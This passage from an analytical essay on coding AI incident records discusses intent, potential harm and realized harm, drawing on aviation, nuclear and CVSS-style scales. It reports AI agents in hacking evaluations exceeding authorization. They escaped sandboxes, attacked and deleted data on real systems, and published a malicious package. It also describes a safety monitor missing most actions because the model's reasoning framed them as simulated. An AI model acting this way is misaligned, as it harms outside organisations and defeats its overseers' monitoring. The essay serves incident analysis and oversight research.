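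In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In its September report, Anthropic withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide the actions, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task.

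The Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most, shows why the company changed its mind. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classed 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified about 1% of them as real. Part of this gap must be because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. But the original did usually take a position, because its reasoning treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

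A second experiment tested whether the stated belief affected the model's actions. The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and edited the preceding text to make the network look more obviously real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. When the inserted text stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

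Weakening the model's belief that it was in a simulation didn't make the attack less common, so "the model thought it was a simulation" is a poor entry for the cause. "The model knew the target was real" isn't much better, because Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. When Anthropic tried to read the model's internal state, it found only weak hints of unstated doubt.

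The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it attacked was real. When asked about this at various points in the run, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization, reasoning that the exercise network could reach the company and that the names matched. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens (chunks of text, roughly the length of words) considering whether its internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a second configuration mistake had disabled the command for doing so, and it tried seven more times before the run ended.

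All of these findings come from Anthropic's assessment of its own products, and much of that assessment relies on AI graders to classify what the models wrote. A record should therefore name Anthropic as the source of each finding, as it would for any company describing its own accident. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

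### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. They also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

The agents in OpenAI's technical report had better reason than the Claude models to think that they were leaving the exercise. A configuration mistake had given the Claude models internet access, whereas the report describes agents that used a previously unknown software flaw to get "beyond their sandbox environment", the closed system in which the tests ran. Having to break through a barrier is some evidence that whatever lies behind it is out of bounds, but it isn't conclusive in a hacking test, where breaking through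 barriers is often the assignment.

OpenAI's report describes an earlier episode in May, when the agents communicated with one another through an internal software store, as "unexpected". The CSETv0 taxonomy defines an accident by unexpected behaviour, so the word matters for coding. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which its staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents compromised the software store and caused an outage. By the time of the break-in, OpenAI had already seen its agents do several things that nobody had asked for, though perhaps nothing that pointed to Hugging Face. It learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

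The agents' apparent aim was narrower than the damage might suggest. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that the models in both companies' incidents seemed focused on completing their evaluations, with no sign of independent goals. An entry for the operator's aim would be different, because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do while keeping them inside the test environment.

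### Can an AI system intend anything?

Some researchers think intent is a property of behaviour that anyone can test for, in machines as well as in people. Ward and colleagues (2024) define it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other choice would have served the agent just as well. Someone who carries an umbrella intends to stay dry, because if they were guaranteed to stay dry, they could leave it at home. They don't intend to drip on the hall carpet, because they would still want the umbrella even if the carpet were going to get wet anyway.

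This definition is useful because it replaces a question about minds with an experiment, and Anthropic ran something close to it. Researchers changed the research model's instructions to let it end an exercise without penalty if the exercise had become impossible. When they re-ran it from the point where the model discovered that its target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. This suggests that it had entered other people's systems to finish the exercise, not for the sake of intruding. A stricter test would give the model the flag and see whether it kept attacking.

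One problem with the definition is that a language model's behaviour can depend on details that have little to do with any goal. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs, but when the same reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A person who had decided to respect the limits would not usually forget them three steps later. A defender of the definition could reply that people's intentions also weaken when they get caught up in a task, and that the record should specify which stage of the run an aim applies to. That is a fair reply, but it means that one re-run from one point can't establish the aim of a 30-hour session.

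*Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (Ashton, 2022) builds on the criminal law of common-law countries instead. An actor has direct intent if it aims at a result, means-end intent if the result is a step towards something else it aims at, and oblique intent if the result is an almost certain side effect. Offences such as fraud and market manipulation depend on why somebody acted, so Ashton argues that without a definition of intent that fits a trading algorithm, nobody can tell the algorithm to avoid those offences or show that it committed one.

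By these definitions, the Claude intrusions look like means-end intent, since the models broke in to get the flag. But whether an act counts as intentional depends on how it is described. Opus 4.7 entered a chat application to find a user's name, which was intentional under almost any definition. Whether it intended to enter *without permission* depends on what it thought it was permitted to do, and a coder who relies on the transcript has only the model's own text as evidence of that.

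Experiments can also help establish intent. In unmodified re-runs, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real and years old made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Unauthorized access was therefore probably not the model's aim. But the model raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of re-runs.

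Others would leave all of this out of incident records and list only what the system did: which machines it entered, what it copied and when it stopped. The AI Incident Database's guide leans this way in its advice on descriptions. Anthropic's reversal is the best argument for the policy, because anyone who had copied the July explanation into an intent field would have had a wrong entry within six weeks. Records of behaviour can also be wrong, but their errors less often change the meaning of an incident. The day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected its count of the neighbouring systems that the research model had penetrated, from several to one.

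Recording behaviour alone makes different failures look the same. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both entered a real company's system during a hacking exercise. A clear notice about permission stopped most of Opus 4.7's attacks, while signs that the network was real did nothing to stop Mythos 5. An engineer with only the two lists of actions would not know that one model responded to a warning notice, or that the other needed a much blunter measure. It is better to record the actions first and the apparent aim in a separate entry, with the tests that support it. A reader who doubts the entry on aim can then still use the record of actions.

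### Four entries instead of one

A single field with the options "intentional" and "unintentional" doesn't fit these incidents well. The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), came close to "unintentional" when it described the cause as a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments". The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 deleted an account from a system it had described as real, or why the runs continued for 10 to 34 hours of active work.

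Another incident supports the same point, though it involved no configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

"Intentional" is also misleading, because it suggests that somebody wanted to harm the companies. Anthropic wanted a test result, and the models' behaviour fits the aim of completing an exercise. The label would also put the early Opus 4.6, which tried eight times to abandon its task, in the same category as a criminal who breaks into a company to steal. The MIT causal taxonomy classifies intent by whether the outcome was expected, but this doesn't settle the question, because the answer may be different for the model and for Anthropic.

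Separate entries for instruction, apparent aim, disregard of evidence and concealment avoid the choice:

| Entry | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Retrieve the flag from a fictional company, without internet access | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application, without internet access | Probably to fill in forms in a practice environment |
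| Apparent aim | Complete the exercise | Complete the exercise | Complete the form-filling task |
| Disregard of evidence | Yes: further signs that the network was real did not change its actions | Yes: it recognized a real company but rarely questioned its permission | Unknown |
| Concealment | Anthropic found none | Anthropic found none | Unknown |

The third entry should record what evidence the system had and whether its behaviour changed in response. It shouldn't use a level of fault from criminal law, where recklessness has to be conscious. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to continue despite possible harm, which requires no finding about consciousness. A coder who copied Anthropic's term into a legal field would record a conclusion about the system's mental state that the company's description of its behaviour doesn't support.

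The concealment entry should cover steps that a system took to hide its actions from the people responsible for it. Inaccurate reasoning belongs elsewhere, even when it has a similar effect. Mythos 5, for example, hid nothing, but its written reasoning still made its attack harder to detect. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

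## Recording what could have happened

After Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, 15 outside systems installed it in the hour or less before the repository took it down. If the package had stayed up for a week, the number might have been far higher. That count therefore depends partly on how quickly the repository reacted, and a record with only that number may understate how dangerous the event was.

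To estimate what could have happened, a coder needs to know what the people and systems involved could do. This capability has four parts, which can vary independently. The table describes each part for the Instagram takeovers and the voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped.

| Part of capability | Instagram takeovers | Voice-cloning scam |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's skill and resources | Could write simple text prompts; no sign of specialist skill | Could get a recording of a voice and telephone the victim |
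| The system's tested abilities | No published test result | No test result, but the imitation fooled the victim |
| Access and permissions in the event | The assistant could link an account to a new email address | The scammer couldn't reach the bank account and needed the victim to send the money |
| Barriers that remained | None that stopped the takeovers | An attentive bank employee |

The Instagram hackers needed little skill because Meta's assistant had a powerful permission. A single "capability" rating would hide this cause, which Meta needs to know to fix the problem, so the record has separate entries for the attacker's skill and the AI system's permissions. In incidents without an attacker, such as the Claude intrusions, the entry for the attacker's skill is "not applicable".

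Anyone who wants all four parts today has to collect them from several places. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available sources into three groups: databases of weaknesses in AI systems, catalogues of attackers' techniques, and databases of incidents. The core fields of the AI Incident Database don't record what a system had permission to do or what stopped it. The optional taxonomies cover some of these details, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill them in inconsistently.

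### Why a benchmark score is not enough

The second part, the system's tested abilities, can't reliably measure the whole, because a benchmark score describes average performance under test conditions and an incident's conditions may be very different. Coders may still be tempted to use it that way, since developers publish these scores and looking one up takes a minute.

One difference is the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a certain kind of intrusion, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that fails once will often fail again in the same way, but the score can still understate the risk. It can also overstate the risk when an attack has many steps. A model that completes each step 90% of the time will get through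 ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

A model's access matters at least as much as its benchmark score. If the internet connection in the Claude exercises had been closed, as Anthropic intended, the same models could not have reached other organisations' systems. They also ran without the usual safeguards, so a test of a released version might have understated what they could do. A benchmark score is still worth recording if the coder also records the test conditions and how they differed from those during the event.

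### Aviation: a credible accident and the remaining barriers

Airlines have long had to decide which of their many harmless incidents deserve investigation. One method is Event Risk Classification, which an industry working group called ARMS developed around 2008. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), an assessment by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, explains that the method is based on two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

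The "most credible" outcome is not always the worst one imaginable. If an airliner rolls off the end of a runway at walking pace, somebody can always imagine a fire that kills everyone on board, but a damaged wheel is much more likely. The assessor finds the row for the credible outcome and the column for the barriers:

| Most credible accident outcome | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
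|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a controller mistakenly clears two airliners to the same altitude. Collision warning systems order one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the aircraft pass safely. The credible accident is a mid-air collision, so the event belongs in the top row. The controller failed, so the assessor doesn't count air traffic control as a remaining barrier. The assessor does count the warning systems, which prevented the collision, and the chance that the pilots would have seen each other in time. An assessor who considers this protection limited gives the event a score of 102. If the warning systems had been broken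 and the aircraft had missed each other in cloud by luck, the score would be 2,500.

Neither version of the event caused any harm, but the second scores about 25 times higher. A collision that killed 300 people would also score 2,500, because no barrier held. The ARMS score measures how close an event came to an accident, not whether the accident happened, so it is useful only alongside a separate field for realized harm.

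Airlines can also add up the scores. ICAO slides describe the sum as the historic amount of risk that the organisation took. But 25 events that score 102 each add up to 2,550, slightly more than one lucky escape, and whether that weighting is right depends entirely on the numbers in the matrix. ICAO notes that organisations may change those numbers, so totals from two airlines may not be comparable.

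ICAO lists other limitations. An organisation needs a list of its barriers before it can use the method, and the method assumes that accidents follow a linear chain of events. Nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and its designers didn't intend it for other industries. Its numbers therefore have no particular authority for AI incidents, but its two questions transfer more easily. *Event Risk Scoring*, from the risk advisory company DNV, describes the general approach, which is to construct a reasonably foreseeable accident from the event and then judge how close the event came to that accident by looking at the barriers that did not fail.

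### Nuclear power: a limit on near-disasters

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, but they also have to explain events to a worried public. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", with level 0 for events of no safety significance. Raters assess each event in three areas:

- harm to people and the environment, including releases of radioactive material;
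- damage to radiological barriers inside the facility;
- weakened "defence in depth", meaning the loss of some of the layers of protection that prevent an accident.

The third area is a rating of potential. For events outside operating power reactors, the rater can first ask what INES level the event would have reached if every layer of protection had failed. The rater then counts the independent layers that remained:

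| Safety layers that remained | Worst case would be level 5–7 | Worst case would be level 3–4 | Worst case would be level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rater can add a level for some aggravating factors, such as a poor safety culture, but no defence-in-depth rating can exceed 3. A near-disaster can therefore never reach the levels for actual accidents. The 1989 fire at the Vandellòs nuclear power station in Spain, which disabled several safety systems but caused no radioactive release, is a standard example of a level 3 event.

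This limit is a value judgement, and a reasonable one for a scale meant mainly for public communication. A newspaper reader who sees "level 7" can be sure that something terrible happened. An engineer might prefer the ARMS approach, which gives the maximum score to a lucky escape from a catastrophe. INES doesn't fully separate the two kinds of information either, because the published level is the highest of the three ratings. A level 3 can mean that someone suffered a radiation burn or that a power station nearly lost control of its reactor, and a reader would need the three separate ratings to tell which.

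### Computer security: flaws and events

Computer security has a well-known scale for potential harm, but it rates software flaws instead of events. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, divides its base metrics into two sets. The exploitability metrics measure how easily someone could use a flaw, for example whether they could do it over the internet and whether they would need an account. The impact metrics measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability if they succeeded.

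The *Base* score combines the two sets. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes it as a reasonable worst case, not necessarily the worst imaginable, with no protections in place. Users can adjust the score for their own situation and for what attackers are doing. In an example from *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, an online guide to prioritizing flaws, an unchanged flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 when nobody has reported a way to exploit it, 8.9 when someone has published a demonstration, and 9.3 when attackers are using it.

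NIST, the US standards agency, tested the base score equation against the opinions of the experts who maintain the system. The equation's scores differed by an average of 0.13 points from those of the closest scoring system that fully matched the experts' opinions, well within the 0.5 points that the specification accepts. This is good evidence that the equation reproduces expert judgement, but NIST didn't test whether high-scoring flaws lead to more harm.

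The distinction between flaws and events would be useful for AI. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate, linked records for AI vulnerabilities and AI security incidents. One vulnerability can cause several incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. For the Instagram takeovers, a single vulnerability record could describe how the assistant could be manipulated and what it had permission to change, and the record of each stolen account could link to it.

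The same arrangement would help with entries that don't involve an event, such as the OECD hazard list's entry for the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon. The ARMS questions don't apply to these entries because nothing has started to go wrong, so no barrier has held or failed. A coder could instead describe what the model can do and who has access to it, much as a CVSS assessor describes a flaw, and keep the record out of any count of events.

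### How a weighted score merges the fields again

The US government scores cyber events and collects most of the right information. According to the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, assesses each incident with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). OSCE, a European security organisation, lists the system's eight categories, shown in the table below. They cover the damage so far, the attacker and the attack, and the wider harm that could follow. CISA's own analysts judge the attacker and the potential impact, because a victim usually can't.

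Each answer has a score and each category has a weight. The analyst multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results to get a sum *S*, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 100:

NCISS score = 100 × (*S* − lowest possible *S*) ÷ (highest possible *S* − lowest possible *S*)

The government doesn't publish its actual configuration, so the weights and answers below are invented. NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official web tool, uses illustrative values and recommends that organisations choose their own. In the first event, a state-backed group has entered a power company's control network but hasn't damaged anything. In the second, ordinary criminals have shut down a small clinic's computers. Each answer is scored from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 100%, so the final score is the sum of the points.

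| Category | Weight | Power company: answer | Points | Clinic: answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 20% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Information impact | 15% | 20 | 3 | 60 | 9 |
| Recoverability | 10% | 20 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Observed activity | 15% | 60 | 9 | 100 | 15 |
| Location of observed activity | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Actor characterization | 10% | 100 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
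| Cross-sector dependency | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Potential impact | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **54** | | **54** |

Both events score 54. The clinic gets 32 points from the first three rows, which mostly concern damage that has happened, and 5 from the last three. The power company gets 5 from the first three and 30 from the last three. Equal scores may be acceptable for CISA, which has to decide how urgently to respond and may want to treat the events equally. But a researcher who receives only the scores can't tell which organisation lost its computers.

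Some of the categories also combine different kinds of information before the scores are added. *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the actor category as covering both the attacker's capabilities and intentions. A skilled intruder who is only curious and a clumsy one who wants to cause a blackout might get the same rating. CSIS describes "potential impact" as the scale and significance of the affected organisation. That is easier to establish than what the attack could have done, but a crude phishing email to a power company would get the same high rating as a takeover of its control room.

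A 2015 white paper on CISA's website avoided this by proposing separate categories for the attacker's apparent goal, the specific controls that failed, the assets affected and the type of impact. CVSS offers a compromise, since assessors can publish a short code listing each answer alongside the score. The maintainers of an AI incident database could do the same if they want a headline number.

### Did the AI make the attacker more capable?

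The first two parts of capability overlap when a person uses AI to attack someone. A coder then has to ask how much the system added to what the person could already do.

When AI companies report misuse of their models, they often give their own assessment of how much the models helped. In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described state-backed hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea who had used ChatGPT, including for phishing. OpenAI judged at the time that its model offered only limited, incremental help beyond what existing tools without AI could provide. Anthropic made stronger claims in 2025. One of its reports describes a ransomware seller who seemed unable to build or repair the complicated parts of the software without Claude. Another describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of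 the work.

The last two claims describe different kinds of help. The ransomware seller apparently gained a skill, whereas the espionage group mostly gained labour, since a government can hire skilled hackers. Anthropic also reported that the group relied heavily on common hacking tools and that Claude sometimes invented login details. So the percentage of the work that a model did is a poor measure of how much it added.

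Hoffmann describes three tests that developers can use to assess the potential for misuse. Plausibility is whether the model can do the malicious task at all, performance is how well it does it, and marginal utility is how much it improves on existing ways of doing the task. The third is the hardest to establish after an incident, because it requires a comparison with something that didn't happen. Different claims need different evidence:

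| Claim about the AI system | Useful evidence | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It produced something usable | Chat logs and a test of the output | The user may never have used it |
| It saved the attacker time or money | The attacker's activity before and after | Activity may have risen for another reason |
| It gave the attacker a skill they lacked | Earlier failures, or a trial comparing novices with and without the system | An expert in a hurry may ask a beginner's question |
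| It did something no other tool or hired expert could | A comparison with the best alternatives | Somebody has to know what the alternatives were |

Developers have the chat logs, which outsiders usually don't, so their reports are valuable evidence for the first row but weaker evidence for the others. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon but can't see any harm that follows outside its own systems. A developer also has an interest in the result, since it may want to reassure the public that its model added little, or to show customers and governments how powerful the model is.

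The summary "no new ability" can also be true but misleading. Suppose a scammer writes 50 messages a day by hand and 1% of them succeed, which is one victim every two days. With AI, the scammer sends 5,000 equally convincing messages a day and finds 50 victims. The scammer could already write such messages, but now has 100 times as many victims. A record should therefore separate gains in skill from gains in speed and volume.

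Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for escalating AI incidents to international authorities, including whether AI was a causal factor. For psychological harm from chatbots and for mass-produced sexual deepfakes, they found that nobody could say of a single interaction whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. The question is easier to answer for a whole group of cases. Someone with editing software could have made any one of the fake images that the chatbot Grok produced, but it is hard to see how people would have made about 6,700 an hour, Grok's peak rate, without AI. In such cases, the coder should answer the question for the group and leave the individual record as "unknown".

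### Does harm depend on capability?

Benchmark scores have so far seemed a limited guide to potential harm. In her October 2025 report, Hoffmann writes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and that computing power, a common stand-in for capability, is an inadequate predictor.

She supports this with examples of simple systems that did serious damage. COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Chicago police deployed ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, and an evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. Neither would score well on a general test of AI ability. Both had influential positions in courtrooms or police dispatch, so their potential harm came mainly from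 access and permissions.

These cases are convincing evidence that a system doesn't have to be capable to be harmful. But they don't establish a correlation, and Hoffmann doesn't report a correlation statistic. To calculate one, she would have needed a capability score for each system in her sample of 200 incidents. Outsiders often can't score a system because they don't know which model it contains. The sample also comes from a database that depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories.

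The sample also contains only incidents. Suppose people use a simple system a million times and 100 uses cause harm, while they use a more capable system 10,000 times and 10 uses cause harm. The simple system accounts for ten times as many incidents, even though each use of the capable one is ten times as likely to cause harm. An analyst with only the 110 incident records would wrongly conclude that the simple system is riskier.

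A sample of 200 incidents is also too small to show much about rare disasters. If one incident in 1,000 were catastrophic, a random sample of 200 would contain no catastrophes about 82% of the time. If capability had little effect on everyday harm but a large effect on the worst cases, Hoffmann's data would look much the same as if it had little effect on either.

Capability was clearly necessary for some of the 2026 agent incidents. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and a system that couldn't find or exploit such a flaw would have stayed inside. The incidents are still weak evidence against Hoffmann's conclusion, because there were only a few, all in the unusual setting of a hacking test, and the Claude intrusions also needed a configuration mistake. They are better evidence that capability affects which kinds of harm are possible,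 while access and barriers determine whether a particular system can cause those harms.

Most of these criticisms don't undermine Hoffmann's policy advice. A government that regulated only the most capable models would miss courts, police forces and employers that use simple ones badly. But her data don't support the idea that a government can safely pay less attention to capable models. A better test would compare incidents before and after a company gives its assistant a more capable model, while the assistant's permissions and number of users stay roughly the same.

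### Is potential harm only speculation?

Some people would leave potential harm out of incident records because nobody can observe it. An activist can argue that almost any chatbot error might have killed someone, and the company can reply that it would have caused no further harm. Hindsight makes this worse, because a coder who knows how an event ended may think it had to end that way. A database that lists such guesses next to documented facts could make them seem more credible than they are.

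This is a good argument against an open question such as "how bad could it have been?" but is less persuasive against a question with limits. One useful rule is to imagine removing only the barrier that stopped the event. A spam filter stopped the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Without the filter, an investigator would probably have wasted some time on the tip, but a wrongful conviction would also have required a suspect who fitted the description and a series of mistakes by detectives, lawyers and a jury. The coder should therefore enter "wasted police time" and leave out the conviction.

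Another approach is to decide the potential impact in advance. The *Supporting document CACS methodology*, which covers cyberattacks on Europe's electricity system, bases potential impact on the class of the assets involved, and that class depends on the processes they support. An analyst can look up the class of a control system instead of speculating about whether an attack could have caused a blackout. This loses some detail, because two attacks on assets of the same class get the same potential impact even if one came much closer to succeeding.

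ICAO thinks the ARMS method is also less subjective than an ordinary risk assessment. Because the event has already happened, assessors don't have to estimate how likely it was and only have to judge the barriers that remained. ICAO accepts that this judgement is still partly subjective and recommends that people with operational experience make it. It gives no figures on how often assessors agree, so its claim is plausible but untested.

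Naming a barrier also lets others check whether it worked. After the Mythos 5 intrusion, a coder might have listed Anthropic's AI monitoring as an effective barrier. The company later ran a test in which one monitor missed nearly all of the actions, which would have exposed the mistake and allowed the entry to be revised. If the coder had recorded only a score of 3 for potential harm, readers would have had no specific claim to correct.

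Leaving out potential harm would also hide how serious some incidents could have been. In one case, Gomez and colleagues examined an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated its realized harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but its potential harm at 4 to 5 if somebody had exploited the exposure. Anyone who saw only the first rating would have had little reason to look for the same weakness on other platforms.

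Coders who rely on press articles will often not know which barriers remained. In that case they should enter "unknown", not "none". In the ARMS matrix, a potential catastrophe scores 50 if the remaining barriers were effective and 2,500 if they were not, so a coder who treats missing information as a missing barrier could score an event 50 times too high.

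## Recording what did happen

Realized harm can be hard to record, although it should be the easiest of the three answers because it concerns events that have already happened. Coders often work from articles that describe one harm in detail, leave out others and give only rough numbers. They also have to decide whether the AI system caused the harm.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which journalists uncovered in 2018, shows how much information an incident entry may need to include. The tax authority used a risk model to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes how the authority stopped the families' benefits, which put thousands of households into debt. The model treated a second nationality as high risk, so it disproportionately flagged immigrant families. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents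 from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) reports that many children went into foster care as a result of the accusations.

A full entry has six parts. The answers differ between the three harms, so each harm needs its own column (the ratings of severity and certainty are illustrative):

| Part of the entry | Debt | Unequal treatment | Foster care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered it | Families who lost their benefits | Immigrant families | Children of accused families |
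| Type | Financial loss | Discrimination | Psychological harm, among others |
| Severity | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Number affected | Thousands of households | An unknown share of the accused families | "Many", with no exact figure |
| Causal link to the AI system | The model flagged families as likely fraudsters | The model counted a second nationality against them | Indirect, through the accusations and later decisions by officials |
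| Certainty | High | High | High that it happened, lower for the model's share of the blame |

If a coder entered only "severe, thousands affected", a reader might think that thousands of children had gone into care.

The number affected also needs a definition. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who used Claude in an operation that stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Other hackers got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. The first figure is the number of records stolen, while the second is the number the hackers could reach. Neither is the number of people who later lost money or suffered identity theft. A coder who entered both as "people harmed" would make the airline case look at least 30 times worse without knowing whether it was.

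### CSET's four elements

Hoffmann and Frase wrote their framework at CSET after its annotators had worked through about 100 incidents. It has four elements, and an event is an "AI harm" only if all of them are present:

- an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment;
- a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced;
- a direct link between that harm and a system's behaviour;
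- an AI system.

In a harm event, harm definitely occurred, while in a harm issue it didn't but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. "AI harm" in this framework includes potential harm, but the coder has to record whether the harm was actual or potential.

The third and fourth elements exclude some events that look like AI incidents. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so there was no link to the AI's behaviour. For decades, American hospitals used a formula for kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients. The link to harm was clear, but CSET's definition of AI doesn't cover a fixed formula. All four elements were present when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its AI model was poor at classifying jaywalkers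 as pedestrians and recognized her too late.

To establish the link, the coder asks whether the harm would have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. The system doesn't have to be the only cause. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so even a company with full access to its own system may be unable to answer. CSET's coding form, set out on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, therefore allows "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no".

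For deliberate attacks, a yes-or-no link between the AI and the harm leaves out how much harm the AI added to what the attacker would have caused anyway. Anthropic calls this added harm "uplift". CSET's question is better for deciding whether an event belongs in a database of AI harms, and Anthropic's is better for deciding how much of the damage to attribute to AI.

The definition of harm greatly affects the counts. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 15 annotated incidents in health and social work, but only 7 met CSET's definition of AI harm. In information and communication, 59 of 82 incidents did.

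### Why coders disagree about intangible harm

CSET distinguishes tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, lost income or a damaged car, is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, discrimination or loss of privacy, usually can't be observed directly.

Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, an AI camera broadcasting a Scottish football club's match in October 2020 kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others would argue that it harmed the fans or the referee by causing them emotional distress.

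Coders can't see what the fans felt, but an interviewer could find out. Coders also have different thresholds for how bad a feeling must be before it counts as harm, so they could still disagree even if every fan told an interviewer they were mildly annoyed. A written threshold, such as "distress that lasted more than a day or led the person to seek help", would help, although any threshold will exclude some cases that seem to belong. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

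When CSET adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, it kept separate levels for tangible harm that happened, nearly happened or could happen in future. For intangible harm, it dropped the distinction between events and issues because press reports rarely contained enough detail to tell them apart. This avoids false precision, but a count of intangible harms then includes some that may never have occurred. Keeping the distinction and adding a "can't tell" code would have separated the clear cases from the unclear ones.

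The distinction between tangible and intangible harm also does not measure severity. CSET's rules count scraped skin as a tangible harm and the discrimination against Dutch immigrant families as an intangible one. An analyst who kept only tangible harms because they are easier to verify would therefore exclude the discrimination but still include the scraped skin.

### A severity scale that includes near harm

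CSET's earlier taxonomy, CSETv0, had a single field for overall severity. Its definitions, on the AI Incident Database's page for the taxonomy, combine harm that happened with harm that almost did. The wording below is shortened to the parts most relevant to people:

| Level | Definition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
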